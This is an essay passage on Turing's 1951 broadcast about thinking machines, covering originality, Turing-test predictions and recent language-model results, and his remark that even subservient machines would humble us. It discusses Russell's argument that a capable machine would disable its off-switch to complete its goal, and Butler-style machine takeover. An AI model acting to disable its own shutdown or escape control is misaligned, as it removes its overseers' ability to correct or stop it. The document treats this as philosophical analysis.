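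Turing left out a third position, compatibilism, which many philosophers prefer. Compatibilists hold that a choice can be both determined and free, for instance if it comes from a person's own reasons and nobody forces it. On this view, a computer that is determined does not necessarily lack free will. Proudfoot thinks that Turing had a compatibilist theory, on which a machine acts freely if it seems to do so to the person teaching it. Her reading is difficult to reconcile with the "mere sham" remark, because if freedom depended on how observers respond, a machine that drew exactly the same response as a man could not be a sham.

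### Can a computer originate anything?

Three of the five speakers in the BBC series discussed Lovelace's dictum and reached different verdicts. Hartree accepted it in his talk on 5 May. He granted that a machine playing chess would come very near to what people ordinarily call thinking, but said that someone would still have to programme the sequence of operations. In his version of Lovelace's remark, the machine "can only do" what we know how to make it do, though the word "only" is not in her sentence.

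Three days later, Newman was less sure. He said that a machine follows its instructions as a train follows the points, going to Crewe or Macclesfield depending on how they are set. But he added that it is easy to write a moderately long programme whose course even its author cannot predict, and that listeners should therefore receive the dictum "with some reserve".

Turing said the passage would be false if we read the word "only" into it, as one is tempted to do. A machine can do only what we order it to do, since anything else would be a mechanical fault, but it doesn't follow that we know what the consequences of our orders will be. For example, a programme might start with a whole number, halve it if it is even, triple it and add one if it is odd, and repeat this until it reaches 1. These orders are easy to understand, but few people would guess that a machine starting from 27 takes 111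 steps and reaches a peak of 9,232 on the way.

Turing compared giving a machine such orders to planting a seed, since the plant comes up whether or not the gardener understands germination. He also said that we should be pleased when a machine surprises us, much as a teacher is pleased when a pupil does something that nobody had "explicitly taught" him. If a programme led a machine to do something interesting that its programmers had not anticipated, he was inclined to say that the machine had originated it.

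The seed example shows that people can start a process they don't understand, but we don't credit a seed with originality. Surprise is not enough to show originality either, as Turing had admitted in 1950. He wrote that machines often surprised him because he had done his own calculations in a hurried and slipshod way, and he expected critics to attribute the surprise to "some creative mental act" of his own. The pupil is a better example because the teacher supplies a method of learning and some lessons, and the pupil then applies them to a case the teacher never considered. If we give a child credit for that, we need a reason to refuse it to a machine. We can't give the machine's exact rules as the reason if the child's brain follows exact rules too.

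### Typed answers

Turing also predicted on the radio that by the end of the century a machine would probably be able to answer typed questions so well that it would be "extremely difficult to guess" whether the answers came from a man or a machine. He had made a more exact prediction in *Mind*, where he wrote that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes.

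On 14 January 1952 the BBC broadcast *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?*, a discussion between Turing, Newman, Jefferson and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite. Turing now described a jury instead of a single interrogator. The jurors would judge many times, sometimes with a real man answering, and the machine would pass if it fooled a "considerable proportion" of the jurors. Newman asked how long it would be before a machine stood a chance with "no questions barred", and Turing said at least a hundred years. Gonçalves (2023), in *Irony with a Point*, therefore puts the predicted date around the 2050s.

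*What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, Proudfoot's article in IEEE Spectrum, calls it a myth that Turing expected a machine to pass his test by about 2000. That goes too far, given what he said in May 1951. He may have become more cautious over the next eight months, but more likely he had a harder test in mind in 1952.

Language models have now passed the easier version. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones, Rathi and colleagues (2025) had each participant talk for five minutes with either a person or a machine, then judge which it was. Participants judged OpenAI's GPT-4 to be human 54 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for real people and 22 per cent for ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s.

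Two members of the same team, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, ran a stricter test, closer to Turing's design, and reported it in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Each interrogator typed to a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then chose which was the human, so a perfect imitation would be chosen half the time.

| Machine | How often interrogators chose it as the human |
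|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, told to play a humanlike character | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1, told to play the same character | 56% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o, given no character | 21% |

With GPT-4.5, the interrogators were right only 27 per cent of the time, far below Turing's limit of 70 per cent. His 1950 forecast came true about twenty-five years late. The 1952 forecast is harder to assess, because a five-minute test with an ordinary interrogator is a lenient reading of "no questions barred". The person who posted these results on the Effective Altruism Forum did not think they should count as a pass yet.

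The figure of 73 per cent is odd as a measure of imitation, because an interrogator who reversed every verdict would have been right 73 per cent of the time. People could detect a difference between the two sets of answers, but drew the wrong conclusion from it. The result also depended heavily on the character GPT-4.5 was told to adopt, a shy young person who knows internet slang. Without it, the same model won only 36 per cent of the time. The instructions to write in that character presumably did not make the model any better at thinking.

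The results show that a machine can hold an unscripted conversation on any subject a stranger chooses, which no dictionary of stored replies could do. For someone who counts sensible conversation as thinking, as functionalists about reasoning might, this is evidence that the machine thinks. It has no bearing on Searle's objection, because he assumed that the Chinese room's answers would be perfect.

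## Why would even subservient machines leave us "greatly humbled"?

Towards the end of *Can Digital Computers Think?*, Turing said he had explained the main rational arguments about thinking machines and should also say something about "the irrational arguments". He believed many people were extremely opposed to a machine that thinks "simply because they do not like the idea". He used his last few minutes to discuss what there is to dislike about it.

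Disliking a conclusion is no evidence that it is false, so "irrational" is a fair word if the question is whether machines could think. If the question is whether anyone should build them, disliking the results might be a good reason not to. Turing did not separate the two questions on the radio, but he didn't treat the dislike as groundless, since he went on to call the prospect a danger and something that "can give us anxiety".

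### The closing passage

Turing said that a thinking machine might turn out to be more intelligent than we are, "and then where should we be?" His main argument concludes only that a computer could behave like a brain, but it is a small step from there to a more intelligent machine. If a computer can imitate a brain, a faster computer with the same programme could do a year's thinking in a month. The argument also sets no limit at the human level. Turing thought that imitating a brain more complicated than ours would require a larger computer and a more complicated programme, but not a more complicated computer.

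Even if we could keep such machines subservient, perhaps by "turning off the power at strategic moments", Turing said that "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled".

Turing began that sentence with "even if", so he only supposed that we could keep control and that switching off the power would work. Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, a book about keeping control of AI, calls the switch a solution that Turing suggested, and objects that it may not be available. A sufficiently intelligent machine told to fetch coffee would understand that it can't do so once it is off, so it would have a reason to disable the switch. This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on a switch for safety, but it doesn't affect Turing's remark, which is about how we would feel if the switch did work.

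Keeping machines subservient would limit what they could do to us, but it wouldn't change how we compare with them, which is what would humble us. A chess player who always loses to a computer could avoid another loss by pulling out the plug just before checkmate, but nobody would think she was the better player, because needing to pull the plug would show that she wasn't. In the same way, control over machines could protect our power without protecting our belief that we are the most intelligent species. The phrase "as a species" matters because someone who meets a cleverer person can still take consolation in belonging to the cleverest species, but that consolation would disappear if the cleverer party were a machine.

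Turing next said that "a similar danger and humiliation" threatens us from the pig or the rat, which might one day supersede us. Hardly anyone denies that another animal could, in theory, become more intelligent than we are. We don't worry about it because pigs and rats have lived alongside us for so long "without their intelligence much increasing", and we assume that any change would take several million years. We are therefore reassured by the slowness of evolution, not by any principle that humans must remain the most intelligent species.

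We can't count on machines to develop as slowly as pigs. Turing said that if the new danger comes at all, it will almost certainly come within the next thousand years, so it is "remote but not astronomically remote". That is several thousand times closer than the danger from pigs. He expected machines to give typed answers that could pass for a person's much sooner, by the end of the twentieth century, so he evidently thought that imitating people would be much easier than superseding them.

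Turing said that speakers on this subject usually offered "a grain of comfort" by naming some human characteristic that no machine could ever imitate, such as writing good English, being influenced by sex appeal or smoking a pipe. He could offer no such comfort, "for I believe that no such bounds can be set". He hoped that nobody would put much effort into giving machines a human shape, because he thought such attempts were futile and their results would probably have "the unpleasant quality of artificial flowers". He considered attempts to make a thinking machine more worthwhile, because they would help us find out how we think ourselves.

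### Earlier versions of the thought

Turing had made a point similar to the one about the pig and the rat in *Intelligent Machinery* (Turing, 1948), a report for the National Physical Laboratory that remained unpublished until 1968. Gonçalves quotes the relevant passage. Turing listed five objections to intelligent machines, beginning with an unwillingness to admit that mankind can have "any rivals in intellectual power". He found this as often among intellectual people as among others, and remarked that intellectuals "have more to lose". He wrote that it would be "almost as disagreeable" if another animal species superseded us, and that this was indisputably possible in theory. The second objection was a religious belief that trying to build such machines is "a sort of Promethean irreverence". He called both objections "purely emotional" and doubted that argument would shift them, though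 he thought that producing the machines might have some effect.

In 1950 he called the first of these worries the "Heads in the Sand" objection. People who raise it find the prospect of thinking machines so frightening that they prefer to believe such machines are impossible. Turing thought this feeling affects "most of us who think about it at all", and is probably strongest in intellectual people, because they value the power of thinking more highly than others do. He did not think the objection needed a refutation. "Consolation would be more appropriate", he wrote, and perhaps people should look for it in the transmigration of souls. He had just argued that God could give a machine a soul if He saw fit, so part of the joke may be that a worried reader could hope to be reborn as a machine.

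In *Mind* in 1950, Turing treated command as depending on superiority. He wrote that we would like to prove that Man is necessarily superior, because then there is no danger of him "losing his commanding position". In the 1951 broadcast, he separated the two by imagining us keeping command after losing superiority, and said that we would still feel humbled.

### The other talk of 1951

Writers often confuse this passage with the ending of *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951), a talk Turing gave the same year for the BBC radio programme *The '51 Society*. In that talk, he assumed for the sake of argument that intelligent machines were possible and asked what would follow. He expected great opposition from "intellectuals who were afraid of being put out of a job". He said they would probably be wrong to worry, because they would have plenty to do keeping their intelligence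 up to the machines' standard. Machines would not die, and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He concluded that we should expect them at some stage "to take control", in the way mentioned in Samuel Butler's *Erewhon*.

| | *Can Digital Computers Think?* | *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* |
|---|---|---|
| Who is in control? | Perhaps people, if they can turn off the power | Eventually the machines |
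| Who has something to lose? | The whole species | Intellectuals in particular, then everyone |
| When? | Within a thousand years, if ever | No date, but soon after machine thinking begins |
| Comparison | The pig and the rat | Butler's *Erewhon* |

*Erewhon* (1872) is a satirical novel about a country that has banned machinery after a civil war. The machines in it never take control, but one party argues that they eventually would and warns that "our bondage will steal upon us noiselessly". This is worse than the prospect in the May broadcast, because if people lose control without noticing, there is no strategic moment at which to turn off the power.

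*Alan Turing and evil Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 Oxford University Press blog post, is an example of the confusion. It treats the "greatly humbled" remark as ironic, arguing that Turing signalled irony by citing *Erewhon*. But he cited *Erewhon* in the other talk, and the May script doesn't mention Butler.

### How serious was he?

Introducing both talks in 2004, Copeland called Turing's vision of machines outstripping us and taking control "comic-strip stuff", and wrote that there was more of the same in *Can Digital Computers Think?*, the May talk. Some of its wording fits that description, especially the pipe-smoking machine and the hand on the power switch. But Turing describes no machine takeover in the May talk, so "more of the same" is inaccurate.

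In *Mocking AI Panic*, an article for *IEEE Spectrum*, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot (2015) describes Turing's response to fears about AI as "gentle mockery" with "a serious edge", and thinks he seemed almost to welcome a humiliating lesson for the human race. His lines about irrational arguments and about the pig and the rat support her best. However, he followed the line about pigs with "But this new danger is much closer", which undercuts any reassurance the joke gave. Proudfoot also writes that Turing expected us to feel humbled "if runaway AI comes". He was talking about machines still under control, and her wording turns his remark into an ordinary fear of losing control.

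Gonçalves agrees that Turing was being ironic, but reads the 1951 talks as satire aimed less at humanity than at intellectuals who guarded their status. Turing's other work offers good evidence for this. In a 1947 lecture he predicted that the "masters" who planned a computer's work might resist being replaced by it, by surrounding what they did with mystery and making excuses "couched in well chosen gibberish". He also mentioned intellectual people in the objections he described in 1948 and 1950, and in the *Erewhon* talk. He didn't mention them in the May broadcast, where he spoke of "many people" and "we", and said that we would feel humbled "as a species". The one line in the broadcast that fits Gonçalves's reading well is the dig at speakers who customarily offer a grain of comfort, since those speakers were mostly professors.

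In *Human Compatible*, Russell quotes both talks as statements of concern about the future of AI, and the phrases "new danger" and "can give us anxiety" support that reading. But his quotation from the broadcast leaves out the pig, the rat and the estimate of a thousand years, which makes Turing sound more urgent than he was. In a later essay, *If We Succeed* (2022), Russell goes further and says he believes Turing had in mind machines that take control by pursuing badly chosen fixed objectives. That is Russell's own theory of how AI could go wrong, and Turing didn't give it as the reason in either talk.

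Denis Williams, a friend of Turing's from King's College, recalled that with him "jest and earnestness were often closely intermingled", and this seems the best guide to the May passage. Turing meant what he said about the danger, so Russell's reading is closer than Copeland's. Still, Turing proposed no precautions and ended by recommending the research, which is odd for a warning. In the sentence about being humbled, he supposes that the machines are kept under control, so he isn't warning of danger there.

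### Does being outperformed humble us?

Being outperformed by a machine is humbling only if we lose at something on which we had based our sense of superiority. People don't mind that cranes are stronger than they are or that pocket calculators are better at long division, and in 1950 Turing saw no reason "to penalise a man for losing in a race against an aeroplane". He named the power of thinking as one basis for superiority in the "Heads in the Sand" passage, where he wrote that intellectual people are more inclined than others to rest the superiority of Man on it.

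We could therefore avoid being humbled by basing our self-respect on something else. Mathematicians faced this choice in 2026. On 11 September, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published a declaration called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. According to *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* (Howlett, 2026), it appeared a week after AI solved one of the subject's biggest open problems, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. *AI 수학풀이, 인류 지적활동 위협* (홍, 2026), a Korean news report, says that OpenAI used thousands of AI agents working at once and had a solution in 88 hours.

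The medallists accepted that AI can now solve major problems. They objected that AI companies treat this as a benchmark, when solving problems is only a tool for reaching understanding and a rough measure of it. In the past, someone who solved a famous problem had usually found a new idea on the way. Other mathematicians then discussed and simplified the idea until students could learn it from a textbook. *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (刘, 2026) reports their further argument that teachers set problems to develop students' abilities, not just to get the answers. The medallists fear that if machines judge statements true or false ever faster, people may stop doing the work that leads to new ideas.

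The AI agents were subservient throughout, in that they worked on a problem their owners had chosen. This is the kind of case Turing described, in which machines outclass the people in charge of them. *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Axios, November 2026) covers a different issue, a dispute about control and whether people should ever hand decisions to superintelligent AI. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will, according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Newsweek, November 2026). But keeping people in charge would not have made the mathematicians better than the machines at solving problems.

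Mathematicians were saying this long before machines could beat them, so I don't think the medallists changed their standards because they were losing, as a sceptic could claim. In 1994 the Fields medallist William Thurston argued that the aim of mathematics is human understanding. He thought this explained why a computer proof of the four-colour theorem in the 1970s had left so many colleagues dissatisfied, even though few of them doubted the result.

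Turing refused to offer the comfort that machines could never do some particular thing. The mathematicians' position also differs from that comfort, because one can hold that people should understand mathematics and still believe that machines will understand it better. If the goal is for people to understand, a machine can't do that for them, any more than it can get fit for them. This gives mathematicians a reason to carry on, but it wouldn't stop them from feeling humbled, since a student who finally follows a brilliant proof can still tell that whoever found it was cleverer.

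Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, accepts that the true value of mathematics lies in understanding but predicts that the medallists' objections "will not age well". In his reply in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he points out that some human proofs are already too long for one person to absorb, such as the classification of finite simple groups, which runs to thousands of pages. He expects that interpreting what an AI system produces may take a whole community of mathematicians. In the version of the *Erewhon* talk that Gonçalves quotes, Turing foresaw much the same job for his worried intellectuals, who are kept busy "trying to understand what the machines were trying to say".

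The difference between having an answer and understanding it also matters for Turing's hope that trying to build a thinking machine would teach us a good deal about "how we think ourselves". A machine that successfully imitated a brain might explain very little, because it could be just as mysterious. Turing wanted to educate a machine instead of writing out its whole programme, and he admitted in 1950 that its teacher would often know little about what was going on inside it. But he hoped to learn from the attempt, which can teach people something even when they can't follow the finished machine. Decades of trying have shown, for instance, that chess and algebra are much easier to mechanise than recognising a face or crossing a cluttered room, although most people find chess and algebra harder.
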